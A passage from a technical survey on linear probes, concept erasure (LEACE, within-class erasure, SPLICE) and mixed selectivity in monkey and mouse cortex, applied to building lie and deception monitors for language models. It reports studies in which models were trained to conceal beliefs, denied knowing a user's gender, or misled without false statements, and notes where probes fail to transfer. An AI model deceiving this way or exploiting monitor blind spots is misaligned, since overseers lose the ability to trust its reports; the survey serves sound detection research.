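which is the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the weights that make d′ as large as possible:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other classifier ranks examples better. The AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict how much accuracy a probe loses when a nuisance variable is removed.

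Averages leave out correlations in the noise, which a decoder can use, as an example with two entries shows. Lying raises the first entry by 1 on average and has no effect on the second. The noise in each entry has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.9, perhaps because answer length affects both. A decoder fitted to the averages ignores the second entry and reads along (1, 0), which gives d′ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. LDA reads along (1, −0.9), using the second entry to cancel most of the noise in the first. This raises d′ to 2.29 and the AUROC to 0.95. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, recall rises from 9% to 49%.

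If we treated the noise in each entry as independent, as Kobak and colleagues did for dPCA, we would get (1, 0) again. mTDR estimates a separate noise variance for each neuron but also assumes the noise is independent, and Aoi and colleagues suggest modelling the correlations in future work. Recordings made in separate sessions miss most of the shared noise, but researchers can estimate Σ directly from a language model's activations.

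Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. For an activation with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and its estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than entries. The usual remedy is to add λI to the estimate before inverting it, as in dPCA. As λ increases, the direction of w approaches that of μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two averages.

LDA also treats any other variable that changes within both groups as noise. In the toy example, suppose that half of the lies and half of the honest answers occur inside stories. The variation due to fiction then enters Σ, and LDA gives (1, 2) when there is no other noise and (1, 1) when each entry has independent noise with variance 1. These are the same directions as dPCA's decoder, but LDA does not need labels for fiction. It does need data in which fiction varies within both groups. On the original training data,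 where only the lies occurred inside stories, LDA returns the blended direction (1, 0).

### Erasing a nuisance variable

When researchers do have labels for a nuisance variable such as fiction, they can try to remove it from the activations before training the probe, which is called concept erasure. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at the nuisance variable if and only if every labelled group has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the loss functions normally used in training, a linear classifier can do no better on the real examples than it would if each example were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, these replacements are all identical, so the classifier cannot tell the groups apart.

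LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. For a nuisance variable with two values, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and C is the covariance of all the activations. C⁻¹δ points in the same direction as LDA's weights for the nuisance variable. LEACE thus reads the nuisance variable along its decoder axis and subtracts the corresponding movement along its encoder axis. In the toy example with balanced data and no noise, erasing fiction leaves the lying shift of (2, 1) untouched. Simply deleting the direction (2, −1) would shorten the lying shift from 2.24 to 1.79.

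Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies encoded by the language model BERT. After they erased gender, a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in the share of correct predictions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the vectors with gender erased, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158. The retrained classifier therefore still performed differently for men and women, although no linear classifier could identify gender from the vectors.

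Erasure becomes much more harmful when the nuisance variable is correlated with the target. Suppose that 90% of the answers inside stories are lies, against 10% of the answers outside. The average difference between the two settings is then the fiction shift plus 0.8 of the lying shift, or (3.6, −0.2). LEACE removes this direction. With only two entries, the one score that remains is along (1, 18). Dividing it by 4 for convenience gives:

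| Answer | Score after LEACE | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, outside a story | 0 | 0 |
| Lie, outside a story | 5 | 4 |
| Honest, inside a story | −4 | 0 |
| Lie, inside a story | 1 | 4 |

The average score after LEACE is 0.5 both inside and outside stories, as the method guarantees. But honest fiction now scores far below other honest answers, and most lies score only 1 point above a plain honest answer. The weight vector is also longer, so noise in the activation affects this score about twice as much as the score along (1, 2).

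He and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the target and the nuisance variable are correlated, and the average activations are the same for every value of the nuisance variable, then any linear score whose average depends on the target must also change, on average, with the nuisance variable among examples of the same target class.

They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung and the nuisance variable was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE erased the tube variable, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Part of this drop could be welcome, since the original probe may have used the tube as a shortcut. But when He and colleagues compared only images without tubes, the AUROC still fell from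 0.886 to 0.808. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without one, the same pattern as for lies inside stories.

Their alternative erases the nuisance variable separately within each class of the target. In the toy example, the settings differ by (2, −1) among both lies and honest answers. Removing that direction leaves the score along (1, 2), which does not depend on whether the setting is fictional. On the X-rays, this version gave an AUROC of 0.865, recovering most of the loss. Erasing within classes can also remove interactions. In the four-condition example, the effect of role is (0, 2, 4) among true answers and (0, 2, −4) among false ones, so erasing both directions leaves only the truth axis. Ordinary LEACE would remove (0, 2, 0) and leave the interaction.

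Within-class erasure needs examples of every combination, and the rare ones limit its accuracy. Each held-out test portion of the X-ray data had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The advantage over LEACE also depends on a strong correlation. In a planned test on 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, most of them weakly correlated, He and colleagues found no significant improvement over LEACE in their chosen accuracy measure after correcting for multiple tests.

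In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested a similar approach on probes for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One probe distinguished biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, and was trained on data in which gender matched the profession 90% of the time. Klein then edited new biographies to change only the person's gender. With Qwen, these edits moved an ordinary probe's score by 22% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. After within-class erasure, they moved it by 7%. For a probe of product reviews, adding or removing a first-person reference moved the score by 17% before erasure and 7% after. In both cases, the probes with and without erasure had nearly the same AUROC, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

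Some of the remaining effect may come from the edits, since a language model wrote them and could have changed more than the intended attribute. Klein also found that training on uncorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect without any erasure. Balancing the training set is simpler than erasure when there are enough examples of each combination.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the target in another way. Like LEACE, their method, SPLICE, makes the nuisance variable linearly unreadable, but it also keeps the covariance between the activations and the target unchanged. They prove that a linear probe retrained without a penalty on its weights makes the same predictions after SPLICE as after LEACE, because both projections remove the same directions. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found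 that the two methods differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC for retrained linear probes.

SPLICE can help when the layers that read the activations stay fixed. Holstege and colleagues removed gender stereotypes from Llama models and checked whether the models still used factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a word's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. LEACE reduced this factor to 7.7, while SPLICE reduced it to 13.4. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factor from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving the covariance did not keep the model's behaviour exactly the same.

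### The methods compared

The table describes each method in its basic form. The number of dimensions refers to a variable with two values where that matters.

| Method | Data needed | Dimensions per variable | Interactions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dPCA | Discrete variables, with every combination present | Several, chosen by the user | Separated into their own parts | Mostly averaged out; a penalty limits overfitting |
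| TDR | Labels for all variables, which may be graded and must not change in lockstep | One | Ignored unless a product term is added | Reduced by keeping the leading principal components |
| mTDR | As for TDR, with activity over time | Several, chosen by the Akaike criterion | Ignored unless a product term is added | Separate variance for each neuron, no correlations |
| LDA | Single examples labelled for the target, with other variables changing in both classes | One | Not modelled; they count as noise | Full covariance within classes |
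| LEACE | Examples labelled for the nuisance variable | Removes one | Can remain after erasure | Uses the total covariance to limit damage |
| Within-class erasure (He and colleagues) | Labels for target and nuisance variable, with every combination present | Removes up to two | Removed along with the nuisance variable | Uses the total covariance to limit damage |

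## Mixed selectivity, and properties defined by a combination of variables

Several of these methods ignore interactions between variables or can remove them. This does little harm when a monitor's target is a single variable, but some targets are defined by a combination. For example, a model lies when what it says conflicts with what it believes, so detecting a lie requires information about both. Neuroscientists have studied the same problem in the prefrontal cortex, where many neurons respond to combinations of task variables.

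### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose an animal sees a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. A reward follows blue squares and green diamonds, but not blue diamonds or green squares. Under this exclusive-or (XOR) rule, neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward, but the two together determine it. The table shows the firing rates of four imaginary neurons, in spikes per second.

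| Stimulus | Reward | Colour neuron | Shape neuron | Linear mixed neuron | Nonlinear mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue square | yes | 12 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| blue diamond | no | 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| green square | no | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| green diamond | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The colour and shape neurons have pure selectivity, since each responds to one variable. The linear mixed neuron responds to both, but its rate is the average of the colour and shape neurons' rates, so changing the shape changes its rate by 4, whatever the colour. Shape affects the nonlinear mixed neuron's rate only when the stimulus is blue, so its response includes an interaction between colour and shape.

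No weighted sum of the first three neurons can separate rewarded from unrewarded stimuli. Each neuron's rates for the two rewarded stimuli add up to 16, as do its rates for the two unrewarded ones, so any weighted sum of these neurons also has the same total for both pairs. If both rewarded stimuli scored above a threshold θ and both unrewarded stimuli scored below it, the rewarded total would be more than 2θ and the unrewarded total less than 2θ. The totals are equal, so no threshold works, and adding more neurons of these kinds doesn't help.

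The nonlinear neuron solves the problem because its rates total 24 across the two rewarded stimuli and 8 across the two unrewarded ones. Subtracting the rates of the colour and shape neurons from its rate gives −4 for each rewarded stimulus and −12 for each unrewarded one. The subtraction cancels the separate effects of colour and shape and leaves their interaction.

A readout without an interaction can still classify three of the four stimuli correctly. A threshold of 10 on the linear mixed neuron does this by picking out blue squares, so 75% accuracy on an XOR is not evidence of an interaction. The neuron's AUROC is only 0.5, because blue squares score above both unrewarded stimuli and green diamonds score below both. The 75% baseline came up in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an online discussion of experiments that had found such interactions in a language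 model. One participant, testing another model, reached over 90% accuracy on each of two variables but at most 75% on their XOR.

### Monkeys that remember a sequence

In an experiment on sequence memory, two monkeys saw two different objects, one after the other, from a set of four, and had to remember both the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition). In other blocks, they saw three objects and had to look at the two they remembered, in the right order (recall). The 12 possible ordered pairs and two tasks made 24 conditions. Many of the 237 neurons analysed from the lateral prefrontal cortex had nonlinear mixed selectivity. For example, one neuron responded when a particular object came first, and did so more strongly in the recognition task than in the recall task.

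The researchers estimated the dimensionality of this activity, meaning the smallest number of axes needed to specify the average activity in every condition. Dimensions are hard to count directly because noise scatters the averages in all directions, so they estimated how many binary labellings of the conditions a linear classifier could learn. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to label 24 conditions with 0 or 1. The number that a linear classifier can learn grows exponentially with the dimensionality, so its base-2 logarithm gives an estimate of the dimensionality. In the example with four stimuli, a linear classifier can learn 14 of the 16 possible labellings from the first three neurons. Adding the nonlinear neuron lets it learn the other two, which are XOR and its opposite.

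While the monkeys remembered both objects, the estimated number of dimensions reached 24, the maximum. A linear readout of this activity could therefore learn practically any rule about the 24 conditions. In a simulated population with only pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, the estimate stayed below 8. The estimate for the real activity relied partly on artificial neurons, which the researchers made by swapping the object labels of recorded neurons to enlarge the population. They checked that the swapping did not itself add dimensions.

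They also tested whether the population held information that was missing from every neuron's average response. They added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify which task the monkey was doing. Its accuracy started at chance and rose as the monkey saw more objects. The same method also worked for decoding the identity of each of the two objects.

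For example, a neuron might fire at a rate of 12 for object A during recognition and object B during recall, and at 4 in the other two cases. Its average is 8 in both tasks. But if the object can be identified as A from other neurons, a rate of 12 means recognition. By the LEACE theorem, no single linear score can distinguish the tasks when the averages are equal, so a decoder must first narrow down the condition and then infer the task. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

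The monkeys' mistakes suggest that the interactions matter for behaviour. The researchers compared correct and error trials in the recall task, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. Recall has 12 conditions, and the dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials but much lower on error trials. Yet a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as well before wrong answers as before correct ones. When the researchers removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, dimensionality no longer differed significantly between correct and error trials, but the difference remained when they removed the linear part instead. So the neurons still encoded the individual objects when the monkeys erred, but the activity that combined this information had weakened.

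Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, found something similar in mice. Each mouse ran through a virtual maze, remembered whether the walls had been black or white, and later had to turn towards the matching colour. The correct turn is an XOR of the remembered colour and the arrangement of the colours at the junction. Neurons that mixed the two emerged as the mice learned the task, and they carried more information before correct choices than before errors. Both findings are correlations. Kira and colleagues also silenced whole brain areas, which impaired the mice's choices but could not isolate the effect of the mixed neurons.

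### Why random mixing does not transfer

Mixing also makes a code more resistant to noise, as Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) showed mathematically in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*. They compared codes in which each neuron responds to a particular combination of O of the K features. The squared distance between the two most similar stimuli, divided by the energy the code uses, is 2O/K. With colour and shape, K is 2, so pure neurons (O = 1) give a ratio of 1, while neurons for specific combinations such as "red square" (O = 2) give a ratio of 2. For the same energy, the combination code puts the closest stimuli about 41% further apart, so noise causes fewer confusions.

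The same code does not let a probe generalise. In its simplest form, a different neuron responds to each combination, so a colour probe trained on squares learns to compare the "red square" and "blue square" neurons. Neither neuron responds when the animal sees a triangle, so the probe performs at chance on triangles.

Random mixing leads to the same failure in a less obvious way. Write the average activity, after subtracting the overall mean, as

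x = c·u + s·v + c·s·w

where c is +1 for blue and −1 for green, and s is +1 for squares and −1 for diamonds. The vectors u, v and w show how colour, shape and their interaction move the activity. If each neuron's responses to the three are independent random numbers with the same spread, then u, v and w have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal in a large population.

Now train a colour probe on squares only. Blue and green squares differ by 2(u + w), so the probe reads along u + w. Among diamonds, s is −1 and the difference between blue and green becomes 2(u − w). The gap between the scores on diamonds, divided by the gap on squares, is

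(|u|² − |w|²) / (|u|² + |w|²)

If u and w are equally long, the ratio is zero, so the probe performs at chance on diamonds even if it was perfect on squares. Adding neurons only brings the result closer to zero. If w is half as long as u, the ratio is 0.6 and the probe transfers with a weaker signal. If w is twice as long as u, the ratio is −0.6 and the probe ranks the colours in the wrong order.

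This result also bears on why linear probes on language models often transfer fairly well when features of the text change. If the models represented every XOR as strongly as the variables that make it up, the probes should fail whenever any feature changed. A participant in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* argued that variables that are useful to the model account for more of the variance than incidental combinations of them. In the formula, this makes w shorter than u.

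### Learning the rule

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tracked how the mixing changes as animals learn. Two monkeys saw the sequence of colours and shapes described above, with the same XOR rule for rewards, and only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. The researchers recorded 376 neurons from the first session on and divided the sessions into four stages. On trials that would bring no reward, the monkeys increasingly looked away early as training went on, which showed that they were learning the rule.

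In the first stage, a linear decoder could read colour, shape and their XOR from the population. Wójcik and colleagues could not distinguish the spread of the neurons' responses to these three variables from random mixing. By the fourth stage, decoding had become worse for colour (p = 0.029) and shape (p < 0.001), but not for the XOR (p = 0.81). Decoding also became worse for the shapes' width, which never affected the reward. The first principal component of the condition averages explained 46.6% of the variance at the start and 58.1% at the end. Decoding accuracy also fell when averaged over all 35 ways of splitting the eight combinations of colour, shape and width into two equal groups. Activity had moved towards what Wójcik and colleagues call the minimal model, in which neurons respond only to the XOR.

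In that model, only w is nonzero. An XOR probe trained on blue stimuli then works perfectly on green ones. A colour probe trained on squares gives exactly reversed answers on diamonds, since the formula gives −1. In the recordings, transfer of the XOR probe between conditions improved strongly with learning. But the XOR also predicted the reward, so the probe may have detected the monkey's expectation of juice. Wójcik and colleagues raise this objection and answer it in two ways.

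First, they reanalysed older recordings from monkeys that judged whether two shapes matched. Correct answers brought a reward whether the shapes matched or not, so reward could not explain a signal for matching. Learning again moved the activity towards the minimal model. Second, they gave their own monkeys a new pair of colours, pink and khaki, with the same rule. Each colour now told the monkey which shape would bring a reward, a variable they call context. They examined context before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward.

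At first, a neuron's preference between the two contexts in the old colours was not significantly correlated with its preference in the new ones (r = −0.15). By the last stage, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours transferred better to the other pair. Within a single pair, context was as easy to decode at the start as at the end, so an ordinary test on held-out trials would not have detected the change that improved transfer.

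The electrodes moved before every session, so the recordings from each stage cover different neurons. They are evidence about the makeup of the population and cannot show individual neurons changing.

High dimensionality accompanied correct answers in the monkeys' sequence task, whereas learning reduced dimensionality in their XOR task. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in the tasks and the training explain these seemingly conflicting results. In the sequence task, the monkeys had to keep track of two objects, their order and the type of test, and had learned the task in parts. In the XOR task, a single yes-or-no variable was enough to predict the reward, and the monkeys saw the whole task from the first day.

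Artificial networks illustrate why good performance doesn't guarantee a code that transfers. Wójcik and colleagues trained networks of 400 units on the reward rule. With a strong penalty on activity, the units learned to respond only to the XOR. Without a strong penalty, they kept responding to random mixtures of variables. The networks received the XOR as a ready-made input, so the experiment shows which signals a network keeps but not how it learns to compute them.

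### A lie as an interaction

Lying has the same structure as the XOR rule. Let t be +1 if a model holds a claim to be true and −1 if it holds the claim to be false. Let s be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The product ts is then +1 for honest answers and −1 for lies.

| The model holds the claim | The model's answer | s − t | ts | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | asserts it | 0 | +1 | no |
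| true | denies it | −2 | −1 | yes |
| false | asserts it | 2 | −1 | yes |
| false | denies it | 0 | +1 | no |

When all four cases are equally common, a probe for t alone or s alone performs at chance. The difference s − t performs a little better. With a threshold of 1, it detects every false assertion without false alarms, but it gives false denials the lowest scores.

Labelling lies correctly also requires measuring both variables. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, first establishes what a model believes by asking a neutral question three times and then two more about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, the benchmark does not count the model as having lied. *Did you lie?* makes a similar point about models trained to say false things. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may now believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex, and neither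 would be a lie. The paper surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

A dataset can also make lying look like a single variable by holding the other one fixed. If a model always asserts and never denies, every lie is an assertion of something it holds false, and a probe for t is enough. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account of a lie-detection contest in July 2026, describes an extreme case. The group took 60 trivia questions that Google's Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, that the model didn't know. Whether the reply was a lie therefore depended only on the model's knowledge. Other language models, which read only the text, separated the two groups of questions with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether the judging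 model could answer the question itself gave about 0.82. A detector can do well on such data without comparing what the model knows with what it says.

Even a perfect mismatch detector would misjudge some cases of deception and honesty. EleutherAI points out that someone who says "Great weather today" in heavy rain asserts something they believe false without trying to mislead anyone. In long tasks, an AI agent can also deceive by leaving things out or giving a distorted report, without making any single false claim that could be compared with a belief. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false. Probes trained on true and false statements were significantly better at detecting lies than this kind of deception.

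### Does the model compute the mismatch?

A linear monitor can detect both kinds of lie only if the activations contain the product ts, or something close to it. There is good reason to expect that they do, because a model often has to determine whether a statement in its context is correct, which requires comparing the statement with information it has learned.

Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe provides evidence for it. They trained the probe on simple statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, including negated ones. They also added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, and filled in each question with both the right and the wrong answer. In these examples, a correct answer breaks the instruction, so the probe can't succeed by detecting obedience. It also can't rely on the word "yes", which is correct for some questions and incorrect for others.

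On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.976 when both followed the same character prompt. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.438 on the same test. Because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of questions with "yes" and "no" as the right answer, the result suggests that the model linearly represents whether an answer is correct, which depends on both the answer and the facts. The probe's AUROC on the character data was at least 0.900 for all three models tested.

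The test is less informative about belief, because von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question on which the model's normal answer was wrong. In the remaining questions, the model's beliefs always matched the facts, so a probe for factual errors would get the same score as a probe for lies.

Another approach is to make the model compare the two itself. *Did you lie?* asks the model a follow-up question about whether it just lied, and applies a probe to the activations at its answer. The question is meant to make the mismatch more prominent. This helped with models trained to conceal something, but not enough. One of these models used feminine French word endings because it believed the user was a woman, and then denied knowing the user's gender. For 13 models whose written reasoning confirmed such beliefs, the follow-up probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, while the instruction-pair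 probe and a classifier based on output probabilities were close to 0.5. On lies the prompt asked for, all three had medians between 0.81 and 0.85.

These trained models had the beliefs, since the beliefs appeared in their reasoning. The drop could mean that the models did not compute the mismatch while answering, or that they represented it along a direction the probes had not learned. Both explanations are consistent with the accuracy figures.

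If a model holds t and s in separate directions without computing their product, the probe could compute it instead. A quadratic probe does this by adding products of entries to the linear score:

score = w·x + xᵀWx + b

Here W is a table with a weight for each pair of activation entries. If the first two entries are t and s, a weight of −1 on their product would detect both kinds of lie.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tried this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous procedure or hiding the user's gender. The quadratic probe had a mean AUROC of 0.42 and logistic regression had 0.47, both slightly worse than guessing. On denials of dangerous knowledge, logistic regression scored 0.13 to 0.14, which means it usually rated honest answers as more likely to be lies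 than the actual lies. But when they trained a new linear probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, the mean AUROC was 0.93.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new probes read activations after a follow-up question about deception, and only one of the transferred probes did. Still, it shows that a linear probe could separate the lies within each dataset. The transferred probes lacked a direction that worked across datasets, and using more flexible probes did not solve this. The entries of an activation have millions of distinct products, most of them unrelated to lying. Moustafa and colleagues restricted W to keep the number of weights manageable, but their probe still had more ways than a linear one to fit chance patterns in the training data.

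### Many probes fit, few transfer

The sequence experiment shows how large this problem can become. With 24 dimensions, a linear classifier can learn any labelling of the 24 conditions. If a researcher has labelled examples from only 12 conditions, there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to label the rest, and for each there is a linear probe that fits the training data perfectly. The researcher can't tell from the training labels which of these probes is right.

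A low-dimensional code limits which groupings a linear probe can learn. If the activity for the four coloured shapes contains no interaction between colour and shape, a probe that scores blue squares above the threshold and blue diamonds and green squares below it must also score green diamonds below it. The XOR rule groups green diamonds with blue squares, so the probe gets them wrong. A low-dimensional code transfers well only for the variables it preserves, so it helps a lie detector only if the mismatch is one of those variables.

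In language models, an interaction between truth and negation affects how probes transfer. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes two directions: one follows whether a statement is true, and the other follows truth with its sign reversed for negated statements. These correspond to u and w in the earlier formula. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up a mix of the two, so part of its signal reverses on negated statements. When EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a wide range of deception datasets, each had an AUROC significantly below 0.5 on at least one dataset. A strong interaction could explain some of these reversals, but so could training labels that coincided with some other variable.

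Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels w if each kind is equally common among true and false statements. The difference between the true and false averages is then 2u, and a probe along u works on both kinds. Balancing each nuisance variable separately within both classes is enough to cancel its two-way interaction with the target, so the training data doesn't need every combination of nuisance variables. Cancelling three-way interactions requires balancing pairs of variables. But if the property affects the activity only through an interaction, u is zero, the balanced averages are identical, and no single linear probe can detect the property in both settings.

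## Whether language models keep variables in separate subspaces

Linear demixing weakens the signal when variables move the activation in similar directions, as the toy example of lying and fiction showed. If θ is the angle between the encoder axes for deception and a nuisance variable, a decoder unaffected by the nuisance variable keeps a fraction sin θ of the deception signal, or 17% at 10°. With several nuisance variables, θ is the angle between the deception axis and the subspace they span. Evidence on these angles comes from models ranging from small transformers trained on artificial data to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

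### Five hidden factors

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data with an exactly known structure. Five random processes run in parallel, and each token encodes the outputs of all five at one step. There are 432 possible combinations of outputs, and nothing about a token reveals which combination it stands for. To predict the next token well, the model has to estimate the state of every process from the tokens so far.

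The estimate for a process with three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers describe it. A model could store the five estimates jointly, with a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions. Or it could store them separately, in a factored code with 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. If the processes are independent, the factored code loses no information, because the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities.

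A joint code differs from a factored code in the same way that nonlinear mixing differs from linear mixing. For two yes-or-no processes with probabilities p and q, a factored code contains p and q, while a joint code also contains their interaction, pq.

The main model had four layers and activations with 120 entries. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to capture 95% of the variance. After training, 11 were enough, close to the 10 predicted for a factored code and far below the 135 predicted for a joint code. Activations with 120 entries cannot hold the full joint code, so the similar results from models with 480 entries are more convincing.

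To test whether each process had its own share of these dimensions, Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and ran PCA on the activations. The dimensions of the five resulting subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12. These numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly orthogonal, so the separation was nearly complete. During training, the overlap between processes fell sharply in the first two components of each, the two that the theory predicts, but not in the later ones.

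The untrained models are an important baseline because random directions can also be nearly orthogonal. The untrained models' subspaces overlapped substantially, so training must have produced the separation. The separation also appeared when each process depended on the ones before it in a chain, which made the processes' states correlated.

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. The input doesn't show which tokens were replaced, so the best estimates for the five processes become linked, and a factored code makes worse predictions than a joint one. The models' activations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, and the models recovered some of the lost accuracy.

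A factored code keeps variables in separate subspaces, which suits demixing. But it could make lies harder to detect, because a linear probe can read a mismatch between what the model believes and what it asserts only if the model also represents the mismatch itself.

### Separate probes, shared movement

In pretrained models, researchers often check for separation by comparing the weights of different probes. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this for six properties, including whether the model is taking a test and how high the stakes are. For each property, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with a different framing sentence. For example, one prompt might say the answer will be scored, and the other that a friend is asking casually. Across five models with up to 235 billion parameters,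 the largest cosine similarity between two probes' weights was 0.25, and the mean was below 0.06.

Probe weights are decoder axes, so this apparent separation may not hold for the encoder axes. Li and colleagues also ran PCA on the encoder axes, which are the differences between the average activations for each pair of framings. One component explained 68 to 97% of their variance. The six framings therefore seem to move the activation largely along one shared line, although a single framing with a much larger effect than the others could produce a similar figure. Li and colleagues interpret the shared component as a signal that the prompt has been modified, which is puzzling because both versions of each prompt contain an added sentence.

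A small example shows how both findings can be true. If one property shifts the activation by (3, 1, 0) and another by (3, 0, 1), the cosine between the shifts is 0.9. Yet the decoders (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, and each reads one property without responding to the other. Both decoders ignore the shared first entry, so each picks up only 32% of the length of its shift. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* found the same pattern in text embeddings, where the vectors for different events in a story pointed in similar directions but the classifiers that distinguished the events had nearly orthogonal weights.

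*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction used to read it, and that different features can have almost the same representation direction. Neither is possible if all the vectors must have lengths near 1, but trained models don't have that restriction.

The cosine between two probes is therefore a poor test of demixing. A low cosine is also weak evidence because, according to *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026), near-orthogonality is the default in high-dimensional spaces. A better test measures how much each probe's score changes when only the other probe's property changes.

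Encoder axes for related concepts are at least distinct. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared 1,036 concept vectors in each of three models. To estimate how much of the angle between two concepts could be due to sampling, it split the stories for each concept in half and built a vector from each half. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. Few of these directions can therefore be exactly parallel, but the angles between them may still be small. With enough stories, the noise would be so low that even two directions 5° apart would exceed this ratio, and a decoder separating them would keep only 9% of the signal.

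### A context the model has to infer

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies a variable that never appears in the text. On each trial, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers left or right. The transcript then records the correct answer and its reward, $25 or $5. The variable is a hidden context that determines which answer is correct for each word. It changes without warning every 15 to 32 trials, which flips the correct answer for all four words.

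A model that infers the context can correct itself on the other three words after one mistake, while a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if the model's answers to the next new word after the mistake were correct more often than chance. They tested 11 open Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

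Context, answer and reward have two values each, which makes eight conditions. These conditions also correspond to four words in two contexts, since each word has its own combination of answer and reward within a context. Zeng and Wang read the activations at a baseline stage, just before the new word appears, and at a stimulus stage, after the word but before the answer. They kept only correct trials and usually joined the activations from many layers into one vector.

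They used three measures. Decoding accuracy shows whether a linear classifier can read a variable. Cross-condition generalisation shows whether a classifier trained in some conditions works in others. The parallelism score is the cosine between the shifts that a variable causes in different settings, so a score of 1 means the direction is always the same. In the earlier notation for colour and shape, the shifts in two settings are 2(u + w) and 2(u − w). If these shifts are equally long, their cosine is (|u|² − |w|²)/(|u|² + |w|²), the same ratio that predicted how well a colour probe would transfer.

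The table gives the results at the stimulus stage, averaged over all pairs of words.

| Variable | Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context | Parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Word | Cross-condition generalisation | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word | Parallelism | 0.954 | 0.966 |

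Word identity, which is visible in the text, had almost the same direction in both contexts. The direction for context depended much more on the word. By the formula, a parallelism of 0.495 corresponds to an interaction 58% as long as the main effect, compared with 13% for word identity. Noise in the averages also lowers the cosine, so the true interaction may be smaller. Even so, a context probe lost little accuracy when applied to new words, so a variable's direction can vary quite a lot before a probe stops transferring.

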